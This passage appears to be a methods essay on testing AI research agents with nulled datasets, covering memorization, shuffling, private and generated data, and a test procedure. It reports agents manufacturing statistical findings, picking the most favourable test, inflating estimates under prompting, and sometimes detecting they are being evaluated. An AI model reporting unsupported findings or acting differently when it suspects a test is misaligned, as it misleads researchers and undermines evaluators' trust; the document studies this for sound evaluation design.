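Few published runs show agents treating the data as altered or faulty. In the clearest case, Zhang and Li took RHO, a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells, and moved its activity to the cone cells in the data. Sonnet 5 found the gene far more active in cones. In its answer, it reported that the column "looks mis-annotated" but still chose "rods" on the basis of known biology. The benchmark marked the answer as correct.

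Zhang and Li point out that treating a surprising measurement as an error can be good scientific practice. The agent, however, did so only when the evidence contradicted the expected answer. With a nulled dataset, an agent with the same habit would report a false positive and note that the data look wrong.

None of these studies prints a run in which an agent names the public dataset, says that someone has altered it, and withholds a conclusion for that reason. The agent that found a swap came close, but it relied on an old file name left in the file, not on remembering the data. Such runs may still occur. Zhang and Li's main test gave agents no way to withhold an answer, and an agent's doubts could go unreported when researchers publish only its final conclusions.

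Asking agents to look for tampering may also lead them to reject good data. Wan and Zhu told Opus 5.5 on four tasks that its main job was to find flaws in the simulated laboratory. It claimed 39 flaws, of which 13 were real, 11 were acceptable limits of the simulation and 15 were false alarms. On a task built from public data, every result it called physically implausible was a real measurement. On two tasks, it dismissed the evidence it needed to solve the problem as a flaw. A tester who wants to know whether an agent flags nulled datasets therefore also has to count how often it flags intact ones.

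## How memorization distorts the score of a null probe

Memorization can raise or lower the score of a null probe. A simple model shows how large the error could be. The model is only an illustration and doesn't come from the literature.

Suppose that in a share $a$ of runs, the agent gives the published answer from memory. In a share $s$, it notices that someone has altered the data and reports no effect for that reason. In all other runs, it analyses the data in its usual way and manufactures a finding at a rate $m$. The tester then observes a false-positive rate of

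$$\text{observed rate} = a\,k + (1 - a - s)\,m,$$

where $k$ is 1 if the published study found an effect and 0 if it found none. The tester wants to know $m$. The table shows what the tester would see if $m$ were 20%.

| Answers from memory ($a$) | Spots the alteration ($s$) | Published finding | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | either | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | effect | 44% |
| 30% | 0% | no effect | 14% |
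| 0% | 50% | either | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | effect | 18% |

The 18% in the last row is close to the right value only by coincidence, because the agent behaved as it would on unfamiliar data in just 40% of those runs.

Subtracting $m$ from the observed rate gives the error, $a(k-m) - s\,m$. When the published finding is positive, recall raises the observed rate by $a(1-m)$ and suspicion lowers it by $s\,m$. If $m$ is 20%, the two effects cancel when the agent spots the alteration four times as often as it answers from memory.

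Recall therefore raises the scores of careful agents most. Answering 30% of runs from memory adds 24 points to the score of an agent that otherwise manufactures findings 20% of the time, but only 3 points if it otherwise does so 90% of the time. Suspicion lowers the scores of careless agents most. Spotting the alteration in half the runs removes 45 points from the score of the 90% agent and 10 from that of the 20% agent.

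Nobody has measured $s$ for null probes. Free Systems, a research network that studies AI and politics, reports in its newsletter *Things Are Getting Stranger* that agents in its experiments sometimes detect that they are being tested. The newsletter also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of evaluation transcripts. That figure is not an estimate of $s$, because an agent can suspect a test and still analyse the data as usual. If every such suspicion did lead to the answer "no effect", an $m$ of 20% would appear as 14%.

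Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use a similar formula for false positives in science generally. Let $\gamma$ be the chance that a system produces a convincing result when there is nothing to find, $\lambda$ the degree to which the answer has leaked into the analysis, and $r$ the chance that a leaked path gives a positive result. The false-positive rate of one analysis is $(1-\lambda)\gamma + \lambda r$, which matches the model above when nobody spots the alteration. For $n$ independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is

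$$1 - \big(1 - (1-\lambda)\gamma - \lambda r\big)^{n}.$$

With $\gamma$ at 5%, five analyses and no leakage, the formula gives a rate of 23%. With $\lambda$ at 10% and $r$ at 1, the rate rises to 54%. The formula probably overstates the effect of memory, because an agent that remembers the answer in one analysis will usually remember it in the next. If the agent instead remembers the answer in 10% of whole runs, the rate is only about 30%.

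A single observed rate isn't enough to estimate $a$, $s$ and $m$ separately. But if the published finding is positive, every run answered from memory is a "yes", so $a$ can't be larger than the observed rate. A low score on a dataset with a famous positive result is therefore evidence that the agent rarely answered from memory.

### Eleven shuffled datasets

The null probes by Rewolinski and colleagues provide such scores. The researchers ran GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on fully shuffled versions of each of their eleven BLADE datasets and 100 times on unshuffled data. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). In the prompt, they instructed it to answer "no" if the evidence lacked consistent statistical significance.

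The unshuffled runs were not completely unaltered. In both sets, the researchers divided the 100 runs equally among five small changes:

- adding irrelevant columns
- anonymizing the column names
- rearranging the column names
- stating a strong belief that the answer was "yes"
- stating a strong belief that the answer was "no"

The table gives the average answers. It also shows how many of the 100 shuffled runs, at most, can have scored above 50.

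| Subject of the question | Shuffled, average | Intact, average | Most possible "yes" runs on shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors' beauty | 7.2 | 69.9 | 1 |
| Student-teacher ratios | 17.3 | 55.8 | 9 |
| Hurricane names | 21.1 | 27.6 | 2 |
| Red cards in soccer | 23.2 | 64.3 | 3 |
| Contests between monkey groups | 24.5 | 29.9 | 2 |
| Web layout and dyslexia | 24.6 | 21.4 | 3 |
| Tooth loss in humans and other primates | 26.5 | 93.9 | 31 |
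| Gender and mortgages | 29.8 | 53.5 | 6 |
| Nut-cracking chimpanzees | 30.4 | 70.0 | 21 |
| Children and affairs | 30.5 | 20.5 | 46 |
| Children following a majority | 31.9 | 34.5 | 51 |

The last column follows from the published averages and standard deviations. If the answers have an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, Cantelli's inequality limits the share that can be 51 or higher:

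$$\text{share} \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (51-\mu)^2}.$$

For instructors' beauty, the standard deviation is 5.72, so the limit is 32.7/(32.7 + 1920), or 1.7%. At most one run in 100 can have produced a "yes". The true numbers may be much lower than these upper limits.

The beauty result is strong evidence against frequent recall in this test. If the agent had answered from memory in 10% of runs, it should have answered "yes" about ten times. Similarly, 86% of runs on the intact red-card data scored above 50, compared with at most 3% of runs on the shuffled data.

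Recall should also produce higher shuffled scores on datasets where the intact data give a "yes", but the shuffled scores average 22.4 for the six datasets with an intact average above 50 and 26.5 for the other five. The difference is too small to mean much with eleven datasets, and most of it comes from the beauty data.

Low scores don't rule out suspicion, because an agent that recognized the beauty data and noticed the missing relationship might also have answered with a strong "no". The impossible rows that a full shuffle can create might have made an agent suspicious too. But Rewolinski and colleagues also tried the milder alteration of replacing only the outcome with random draws. None of the eleven datasets then produced an average reliably above 50, so the lack of positive answers doesn't depend on the full shuffle.

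Rewolinski and colleagues warn that the model may have seen the BLADE datasets in training, which could have biased some of its answers. The research question still named the subject in their anonymized runs, so those runs can't show whether this happened.

### Shuffled runs that said "yes"

The agent answered "yes" in some shuffled runs, and Rewolinski and colleagues print its explanation for four of them. They attribute the vast majority of such answers to the agent either misunderstanding statistical significance or trying several tests and relying on the most favourable one.

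The affairs run, whose counts the shuffle left unchanged, scored 80. The agent's comparison of people with and without children gave a p-value of 0.78, and a regression with seven other variables gave 0.87. The agent still concluded that the data provide evidence that people with children have fewer affairs. Rewolinski and colleagues think it took high p-values as a sign of high significance. The score of 80 lies between the two p-values when they are read as percentages, though that may be a coincidence.

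Memory of the original data is a poor explanation for this run, because affairs were more common among parents in that data. A general belief that parents are more faithful would fit the answer, but the agent would also apply that belief to a new dataset.

Memory is a better explanation for the tooth-loss run. The question was whether modern humans lose more teeth than other primates, and the agent answered 60. Humans had lost 464 of 8,603 teeth (5.39%), slightly less than the 263 of 4,819 (5.46%) for the three groups of other primates combined. None of the agent's comparisons between humans and another group was significant after adjustment for age, sex and type of tooth. The agent still wrote that humans "tend to have higher" rates. It gave the same answer on the intact data, with an average of 93.9.

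The agent could have written the same sentence out of carelessness. Humans were slightly ahead in two of the three adjusted comparisons, so an agent that counted directions and ignored p-values would have answered "yes". If the tested agent had simply repeated a result it remembered well, one might also expect a score above 60.

In the run on children following a majority, which scored 70, the agent relied on the most favourable of several tests. It tested whether children's behaviour varied with age and culture. Age had no effect in either of its two models, but one difference between the eight sites had a p-value of about 0.006, which the agent took as strong evidence of cultural variation. Each model included seven site comparisons, giving 14 chances to find such a difference. If the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value that low would turn up in about 8% of null datasets.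 A single test of whether the sites differed at all would have avoided the problem.

The nut-cracking run scored 60 because males cracked nuts at half the rate of females, with a p-value of 0.012. Age and help from another chimpanzee had no significant effect. The agent chose its model for good reason, since the counts varied far more than a simpler model allows. A careful analyst might have made the same mistake, because with three independent predictors, at least one is significant in 14% of null datasets. But the agent also usually answered "yes" on the intact data, so memory can't be ruled out.

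A tester can't tell from a transcript whether memory or bad statistics caused a false finding, because the two can work together. An agent that expects humans to lose more teeth may judge weak evidence generously, and its explanation will show only the generous judgement, not the expectation behind it. Yang's agents, for example, reported more false effects when the exposure had a plausible name, even though their estimates were often similar. Citing the original study suggests recall, but the tester learns little if an agent doesn't cite it, since agents that stick to a known answer often don't mention its source.

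### Beliefs that change the analysis

The model above treats answering from memory and manufacturing a finding as separate events. But an agent's beliefs can also change $m$ by influencing which analyses it tries and which one it reports.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* describes an experiment in which agents given opposing beliefs about immigration tested whether it reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, then chose one to report. On the real survey data, the average effects reported by the two groups differed by 0.020. The researchers then created null data by randomly breaking the link between immigration and welfare attitudes. The gap shrank to 0.008 but remained clearly larger than chance would explain.

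A gap of 0.008 means that the two groups' estimates of the change in welfare support for each one-point rise in the share of immigrants differed by 0.8 percentage points. The comparison included only analyses that another AI system had judged free of major errors. The agents had obtained all these figures by running code, so a tester who looked for answers copied from memory would have found none.

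The prompt assigned the beliefs, and the result concerns the size of the estimates, not how often agents claimed an effect. It is unknown whether a remembered finding influences analysis as much as an assigned belief. If it does, comparing results on named and anonymized data would measure both effects together. The combined measurement is enough for most testers, because neither effect would carry over to a dataset the agent has no memory of.

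### False positives with nothing to remember

Agents also report many false effects in data that no model could have memorized. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight unnamed series that might predict them. Each agent built a forecasting model and said whether it would beat a forecast based on the average of past returns. In 110 of the samples, no series had any predictive value.

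Claude Opus 5.5 claimed that its model would win in 34% of these null samples, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%, and the open model Qwen3-32B in 35%. A standard regression test, corrected for the number of predictors tested, gave a false positive in 8% of the same samples.

Liu then told the three commercial agents to claim success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for everything they had tried. For this comparison he reran the two GPT agents without the rule, so their figures differ slightly from those above. The table also shows how often the agents claimed success when a weak but real predictor was present.

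| Agent | Null data, no rule | Null data, rule | Real predictor, no rule | Real predictor, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

One sentence in the prompt almost eliminated the false positives, but the agents also missed many more real effects. This helps explain why GPT-5.2-Codex so rarely answered "yes" on the shuffled beauty data, since its instructions also required statistical significance. Liu's original prompt left the standard of evidence to the agents, so the gap between the low rates on BLADE and Liu's high ones doesn't show that famous data make agents more cautious.

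Adding a sentence about earlier research to the prompt also changed the agents' answers. In a separate set of samples, some with a real predictor, Liu added either a claim that earlier studies had found a genuine signal or a claim that success was very unlikely. Opus 5.5 predicted success in 61% of samples with the optimistic sentence and 32% with the sceptical one. One GPT agent's rates were 59% and 19%, and the other's were 87% and 34%. The optimistic sentence also raised the number of false positives on null data. A remembered finding might have a similar effect, although a statement in the prompt is probably harder to ignore.

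Liu also found that Opus could recall some historical investment returns without tools. If the experiment had used published series, its results would have mixed recall with manufactured findings.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski simulated 100 people with random characteristics and behaviour and asked Claude Code for interesting patterns. It reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. When he asked whether the analysis was robust, it acknowledged that it had run about 25 tests and withdrew the claim. In a second session on the same data, it reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men. With 25 independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 72%, so such findings can occur without memorization.

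### Published null results

If the published study found no effect, an agent that remembers the result answers correctly on a null dataset. In the model, $k$ is then 0 and the observed rate is $(1-a-s)\,m$, which can't exceed $m$, so recall and suspicion both make the agent look more careful than it is.

Memorization matters for *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), in which Asher, Malzahn and colleagues gave two coding agents data from four political science studies with null or near-null published results. They varied how the prompt described the research and how strongly it pressed for significant findings. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts and that the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. It also reports that when the prompt presented a search through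 many analyses as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents ran it and produced inflated estimates. Free Systems, whose network includes one of the experimenters, describes the result similarly.

The stable estimates could reflect sound analysis, or the agents may have remembered that these studies found little. The inflated estimates are more informative because remembering a null result can't inflate an estimate. If memory had any influence, it reduced the inflation. The amount of inflation also depended on how many analytical choices the study's design left open, as one would expect if the agents were searching for a large estimate.

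However, these data were not nulled. A study can report a null result because its sample was too small to detect a real effect, and a "near-null" result may reflect a small real effect. A tester who wants to count false positives would still need to shuffle the data.

Balani and Panda showed that a model can report a null result correctly without remembering it. They asked a model to interpret summaries of invented results, one of which described a null result from a large sample. The model interpreted that result correctly in all 30 responses to a neutral prompt and in all 30 responses to a prompt with instructions to search persistently for any sign of a positive effect. Another AI model judged the responses, so the figures depend on that judge's accuracy. The task was also easier than a null probe because the model received complete statistics and did not have to choose an analysis.

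The model did worse with a summary of a small study. It was under the same pressure to find something positive, and the judge marked all 30 of its responses as wrong, mostly because it confidently claimed there was no effect when the sample was too small to tell. A null probe that records only "effect" or "no effect" would count those answers as correct.

### Separating memory from manufactured findings

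None of these experiments measures all the quantities in the model, but a tester could estimate them by combining three comparisons: famous datasets with unseen ones, famous datasets that have a positive published finding with those that have a null one, and each dataset under its own names with the same dataset anonymized. The tester would null every dataset in the same way.

The table shows what the model predicts if $a$ is 10%, $s$ is 50% and $m$ is 20%. The predictions assume that anonymization covers the research question too, prevents all recognition and has no other effect.

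| Dataset before nulling | Named | Anonymized |
|---|---|---|
| Famous, positive finding | 18% | 20% |
| Famous, null finding | 8% | 20% |
| Unseen | 20% | 20% |

A tester who looked only at the famous dataset with a positive finding would see almost no difference between the named and anonymized versions and might conclude that memory didn't matter. The other rows show that it did. The two kinds of famous dataset differ only in the answer that memory supplies, so $a$ is the difference between 18% and 8%, or 10%. Dividing 8% by the unseen dataset's 20% gives 40%, the share of runs in which the agent behaved normally. The remaining 50% is $s$.

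This calculation assumes that the rows are alike in every other way, which is unlikely with only one dataset in each. GPT-5.2-Codex's average answers on shuffled data ranged from 7 to 32 across the BLADE datasets, and memory may not explain any of that variation. The tester should therefore use several datasets of each kind. Comparing the named and anonymized versions of the same dataset is safer, provided the tester uses the unseen datasets to measure how much the loss of context affects the answers.

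Some suspicion, such as that caused by impossible rows, is unrelated to memory. If the same alteration causes this suspicion equally often in every dataset, the suspicion lowers all the named rates, and $s$ measures only the extra suspicion that comes from recognizing a famous dataset.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) used part of this design when it tested two agents on 54 published papers and reported results separately for papers from before and after each agent's training cutoff. The same split would work for null probes, but recent and older studies may differ in difficulty, which is another reason to include anonymized versions.

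The number of runs depends on the size of the difference. To detect a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, a tester needs approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs in each arm.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% and 44% | about 55 |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
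| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
| 20% and 18% | about 6,000 |

Correcting for lost context takes more runs because it compares two differences. Suppose the rate is 30% for the named famous data and 20% in the other three arms (anonymized famous data, named unseen data, and anonymized unseen data). Detecting that 10-point effect would take about 540 runs per arm.

These figures assume a fresh shuffle for every run, since repeated runs on one shuffle add much less information. When Liu ran Opus three times on each of 20 null samples, all three answers agreed for 80% of the samples. In an exploratory analysis that also included samples with a real predictor, 26% of the variation in Opus's answers came from differences between runs on the same sample. If that figure held for a null probe, 290 runs split evenly across 29 shuffles would give about as much information as 38 independent runs.

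## Private, obscure, new and generated data

Instead of disguising a famous dataset, a tester can use data that the model doesn't remember.

| Kind of data | Why the model shouldn't remember it | Main cost | How the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Rows and results are unpublished | Custody and consent | Someone publishes the rows or the result |
| Obscure | Few copies exist online | Poor documentation | A larger model remembers it, or an agent finds it |
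| New | It postdates the training cutoff | Collecting it | The rows are new but the finding is old |
| Generated | It didn't exist before the test | Realism | The topic still suggests an answer |

The first premise of the argument against famous datasets is that the model has stored the dataset or its published finding. Private, obscure, new and generated data are all meant to make that premise false. Disguising a dataset doesn't change what the model has stored, but removes the clues that connect the altered table with the memory. None of the four kinds of data removes an agent's general expectations about a topic.

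### Private data

The owner of the FICO credit dataset released it for a machine-learning competition, and anyone who wants it must first sign a data usage agreement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could give its column names but showed no sign of having memorized its rows. Bordt and colleagues suggest that the registration requirement may have kept the file out of the training text.

FICO is a weak example of private data. Anyone could register and then post a copy, and researchers have published work on it. Even if registration kept the rows out of a model's training data, the model could have learned the findings from those publications, and memorizing either can spoil a null probe. A hospital's or company's unpublished records would be a better choice, provided that nobody has published results from them.

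Testing an agent on private data can expose the data. Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so every row the agent prints is sent to those servers. If the developer's terms allow training on such requests, a later model may learn the data from the test. Sharing the test transcripts can also expose data, because agents usually print the first few rows. Running an open model on the tester's own machines avoids sending the data away, but it tests only that model.

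Publishing an artificial copy of a dataset can still leak information about the real records. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied tables that language models had generated, either after extra training on a real table or from examples in the prompt. Popular versions of both methods tended to reproduce strings of digits from the real data. An attacker who saw only the generated table could often tell which records had been in the original, in some cases perfectly. Changing digits during generation defeated these attacks with little loss of data quality.

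Private data also raises a consent problem, because patients who agreed to research at their hospital may not have agreed to let it send their records to an AI company. Shuffling the outcome doesn't solve this, since it leaves the rest of each person's row intact. Shuffling every column breaks up the rows, but an unusual job title or diagnosis could still identify someone.

Private data also make the probe harder to check, because other researchers can't rerun it or confirm that the altered data contain no effect unless the tester gives them access.

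### Obscure data

Obscure data are public but rarely copied, so a model is less likely to have memorized them. Bordt and colleagues built a table of this kind from patient data that had been in a public archive since 2018. It covers 102 patients with ten characteristics each, and the task is to predict whether a patient is in intensive or intermediate care. GPT-4 couldn't list the table's columns or reproduce its rows. The researchers had built the table themselves, so no web page contained the data in that form.

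A model may have seen a dataset that passes such tests. Silvestri and colleagues found no sign of contamination in the Mushroom dataset, which has been public for decades. They warn that their test can detect a model's exposure to a dataset but can't rule it out, and they name Mushroom as a case where this matters.

Their result for the Diabetes dataset shows why the warning is needed. They detected no contamination in any of the six models for which they published verdicts, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but Bordt and colleagues had found that a Llama 3 model of that size could recite the dataset's opening rows. The negative result is hard to trust, even if the two studies used slightly different versions.

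By a rough calculation, the multiple-choice test could fail about half the time to detect a model that knew an eighth of the rows. With 200 questions, five options each and the significance threshold of 0.01 that Silvestri and colleagues used, a model would need to score about 30% to have an even chance of being flagged. It would reach that score by knowing one answer in eight and guessing the rest at random.

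Whether a source is obscure also depends on the model. Wan and Zhu asked several models to name the sources of their 52 laboratory tasks.

| Model | Sources named, out of 52 | Conclusions recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-flash | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1 | 0 |

Fable named more sources than any other model, although two of its sixteen answers could be read off the task description. A tester who checked only Qwen would have thought almost all the sources were unknown. The conclusions were much safer from memorization. The answers to many tasks come from a later notebook entry, a correction or a reanalysis, which attract far less attention than the title of a famous article.

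Obscure datasets often lack a good codebook, and there may be no agreed answer for the intact version. A tester can count false positives in a null probe without that answer, but has to plant a known effect to test whether the agent can also find effects that are present.

### New data and training cutoffs

A model can't have memorized data collected after its training cutoff. New data is therefore the most convincing remedy for memorized rows, but only if the tester knows the cutoff.

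Bordt and colleagues made two tables, one about income and one about travel, from the 2022 American Community Survey, a large US census survey. They tested a version of GPT-4 with training text up to December 2023, so some of the survey records could have been online before its cutoff. The model showed no knowledge of either table's columns or rows. This may be as much because the researchers built the tables themselves as because the data was recent.

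The same version had learned Spaceship Titanic's column names, unlike earlier versions of GPT-4. The name "GPT-4" covered models with training cutoffs more than two years apart, so a tester needs to record the exact version and make sure the developer doesn't replace it during the study.

A stated cutoff can mislead in other ways. Developers may use newer text in later stages of training than in the main stage. The relevant date for a finding is also when someone first described it in public, and a conference talk or early draft can come years before the data is released.

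New data can still contain patterns that a model learned in training. GPT-4 had no detectable memory of the people in the 2022 income table, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 57% when codes and rescaled numbers hid the columns' meaning, which suggests that it had already learned a good deal about what predicts income.

Suppose a tester runs a new income survey, shuffles the incomes and asks an agent whether education raises pay. The agent could still answer "yes" because many earlier surveys found that it does. To estimate how often the agent invents effects that nobody has studied, the tester needs a new question as well as new data.

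### Looking the study up

A training cutoff doesn't limit an agent that can search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak.

- The search results may contain addresses that reveal the name of a benchmark or the identifier of a question.
- The agent may find context that narrows down the answer.
- It may find a page with both the question and the correct answer.

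In a null probe on a public dataset, the answer online is usually the published result, which is wrong for the altered data, so an agent that copies it reports a false positive. An agent could also download the original file, compare it with the one it received and discover the alteration. It would then report no effect without having tested for one.

Cutting off internet access prevents both, and Zhang and Li did this for their single-cell tests. But many people use agents with web access, so an offline test is less realistic. Wan and Zhu allowed searches but blocked the source of each task. They used a program to scan everything the agent received through its tools, and discarded any run that contained a blocked phrase. A filter like this can miss a news article that reports the result in different words, and a very famous study may have too many such articles to block.

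### Generated data

If a program draws the outcome at random without using the other columns, the tester knows that the outcome is unrelated to them. The agent also has no rows or published result to remember. Generated data are the only remedy with both advantages. Agents can still be careless with generated data, as the high false-positive rates on simulated investment returns showed, and can still have expectations about the topic. In the invented patient records described earlier, identical numbers produced very different results under the names "alcohol" and "vaccination".

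Generated data should come from an ordinary program that draws random numbers. A language model asked to invent a table might copy digits from real data, as in the experiments by Ward and colleagues, or reproduce real correlations, as GPT-3.5 did for California house prices. Either would remove the main advantage of generated data.

Realism matters not only because an agent might notice that the data look artificial, but also because realistic details can change how often a statistical method raises a false alarm. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested several methods on datasets generated with no interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor didn't depend on another. One version of the data rounded the answers to whole numbers on a four- or five-point scale, like real survey answers. One method raised a false alarm in 20% of 150 rounded datasets. The false-alarm rate of the paper's own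 method also rose above 5% when the rounded data copied the design of the real study.

These tests used fixed methods, not agents, but an agent that chose one of the methods would have the same problem. If a tester generated unrounded numbers, the null test would underestimate the agent's errors on real survey data. If the tester rounded the numbers, some of the false positives would come from a standard method and not from the agent searching for a result. Running a fixed analysis on the same null datasets gives a fairer benchmark than assuming a 5% false-positive rate.

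### POPPER's shuffled biology data

Shuffling real tables is a compromise between public and generated data. Huang, Jin and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) to test POPPER, which uses language models to check hypotheses such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (an immune-system protein).

POPPER breaks a hypothesis into smaller tests. One agent designs each test after seeing the column names and descriptions but not the data, and another agent runs it and returns a p-value. A formula then converts each p-value $p_i$ into a measure of evidence called an e-value:

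$$e_i = \kappa\, p_i^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 10 at the 10% level that Huang and colleagues used. Their figures for ZAP70 fit $\kappa = 1/2$ if POPPER treated the third test, which returned no p-value, as having a p-value of 1. The first test had a p-value of 1, so its e-value was 0.5. The second test's p-value of 0.0088 raised the product to 2.67. The third test would then have halved the product, and the fourth test's p-value of 0.00047 brought it to 30.78, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

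The researchers made null data by randomly shuffling the columns of each dataset. They used two biology collections, drawn from 22 tables with about 85 million records, and DiscoveryBench, whose hypotheses come from published research in six fields. The table shows how often POPPER and some simpler methods accepted a hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and the Interleukin-2 collection. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet unless otherwise noted.

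| Method | DiscoveryBench, null | DiscoveryBench, real | Interleukin-2, null | Interleukin-2, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% | 64% | 8% | 58% |
| POPPER without its relevance check | 13% | 61% | 34% | 90% |
| Model writes the code directly | 15% | 38% | 2% | 14% |
| The same, with OpenAI's o1 | 25% | 42% | 1% | 25% |
| Agent alternates reasoning and code | 8% | 38% | 0% | 1% |

The models that wrote code directly made many more false claims on DiscoveryBench than on the Interleukin-2 data. Memorization might explain this, since DiscoveryBench is one of the benchmarks on which Nie and colleagues found that models kept much of their accuracy without the files. But these models also accepted few true hypotheses about Interleukin-2, so they may have been less likely to accept any hypothesis there, true or false. The experiment had no closed-book test, so it can't show which explanation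 is right.

POPPER's own low rate is weak evidence about whether its models remembered anything, because a formula makes the decision once the p-values are in. The prompt for the final summary also instructs the model to answer "False" if the evidence falls short, even if it believes the hypothesis. Memory could still affect which tests the agents choose and how they code them. The formula also can't correct for bad tests. With the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the null hypotheses about Interleukin-2.

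A column of finished test results can produce apparent evidence even after shuffling has removed every relationship between columns. In one false positive, an agent was supposed to test whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits linked to Interleukin-2. Instead, it looked up a score for the gene's activity in one type of white blood cell and converted that score into a tiny p-value. Shuffling rearranges such scores but doesn't change them, so some gene will always have a high one. The tester should remove columns of test results or regenerate them after the shuffle.

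### Keeping the other relationships

Shuffling each column separately creates impossible rows. Shuffling only the outcome also removes its relationships with harmless background variables such as age. Some methods preserve more of the original structure.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) compares language models' benchmark scores under two testing protocols, so each model has a pair of scores for each test item. For each item, the paper randomly reassigns these pairs among the models, keeping each pair intact. This makes all models equally good on average but leaves the scores for an item as closely related as before. On each of four benchmarks, between 5.0% and 7.0% of 200 shuffles produced at least one false difference, which is consistent with the intended 5%. A tester with several outcomes per person, such as wages and bonuses, could likewise keep each person's outcomes together when shuffling.

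To keep the relationship between wages and age, the tester can shuffle only the part of each wage that age doesn't explain. For the six imaginary workers, a straight line through the data predicts about 23 cents more per hour for each year of age. The tester subtracts the predictions from the wages, shuffles the remainders and adds the predictions back.

| Worker | Age | Took course | Wage | Predicted from age | Remainder | Shuffled remainder | New wage |
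|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | no | 11 | 12.4 | −1.4 | +1.1 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 27 | yes | 16 | 13.5 | +2.5 | −3.3 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 34 | no | 13 | 15.1 | −2.1 | +2.5 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 41 | yes | 20 | 16.7 | +3.3 | −1.4 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 48 | no | 15 | 18.3 | −3.3 | −2.1 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 55 | yes | 21 | 19.9 | +1.1 | +3.3 | 23.2 |

Older workers still tend to earn more, and the new wages no longer match memorized ones. But the workers who took the course are about six years older on average, and this age gap alone would make them earn about 1.4 an hour more than the others, averaged over many shuffles. The data are therefore null only if the analyst adjusts for age. An agent that fails to adjust will report an effect of the course, which is a mistake, but an agent asked only whether the two groups' wages differ would be right to report a difference. The method also assumes that a straight line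 describes the relationship between age and wages well enough. In a fully generated dataset, the tester could set that relationship exactly.

### A procedure for one probe

Suppose a library service lets a tester use unpublished records on 1,200 borrowers. The columns include age, branch, whether they joined online or at a desk, and how many days late they return books. Nobody seems to have run all of the following steps together in a null probe, so each comes with a note on what others have tested and what is only reasoning.

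1. **Choose a question without a well-known answer.** The tester asks whether people who joined online return books later. It should still be plausible, because agents also missed real effects that they found implausible. Experiments with different names on the same data support this step, but nobody has tested this way of choosing questions.

2. **Run a closed-book test.** In fresh sessions with all tools switched off, the tester asks the model 50 times for the most likely answer and, separately, what it knows of the source. Wan and Zhu tested this two-question design, with one call for each question. If the model says "yes" 45 times, it has a strong expectation and the tester should pick another question. The number 50 and the cut-off are judgement calls.

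3. **Test for memorized rows.** The tests should find nothing in unpublished records, but they're cheap and might reveal a leak. Running them on Iris at the same time checks that the prompts work. Bordt and colleagues tested the method, while using Iris as a control is a suggestion.

4. **Null the outcome.** The tester removes the effects of age from the days late, shuffles the remainders within each branch and adds the age effects back, with a fresh shuffle for every run. A fixed analysis on 1,000 shuffles should find an effect in about 50 of them, give or take 14. *Measured or Real?* made a similar check on its own shuffles, but not with an agent.

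5. **Pair it with an unaltered copy.** The agent gets the same prompt for both versions, and one program writes all the files. If its answers don't change, either the real data contain no effect or the agent isn't responding to the data. A third version, in which the tester adds three days to every online member's delay, can separate these explanations. Zhang and Li tested pairs of intact and altered data, and *LLM GerryMandering* planted known effects to test statistical methods. The combination is untested.

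6. **Ask for the source afterwards.** Once the agent has submitted its report, the tester asks where the data came from. Asking earlier could warn the agent. Since these records are unpublished, a confident answer is either an invention or a sign that the agent confused them with a similar public dataset, whose result it may then have used. Wan and Zhu tested questions about sources in separate sessions, but asking at the end of a null probe is only reasoning.

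7. **Retire the dataset after publication.** The tester can publish the question, the false-positive rates and the code that made the nulls while keeping the rows private. Even then, a later model may learn from the report that the right answer was "no effect", so a test of that model needs a new dataset and a new question. That GPT-4 learned Spaceship Titanic's columns between versions supports this step, but nobody has measured how quickly a published null probe stops working.
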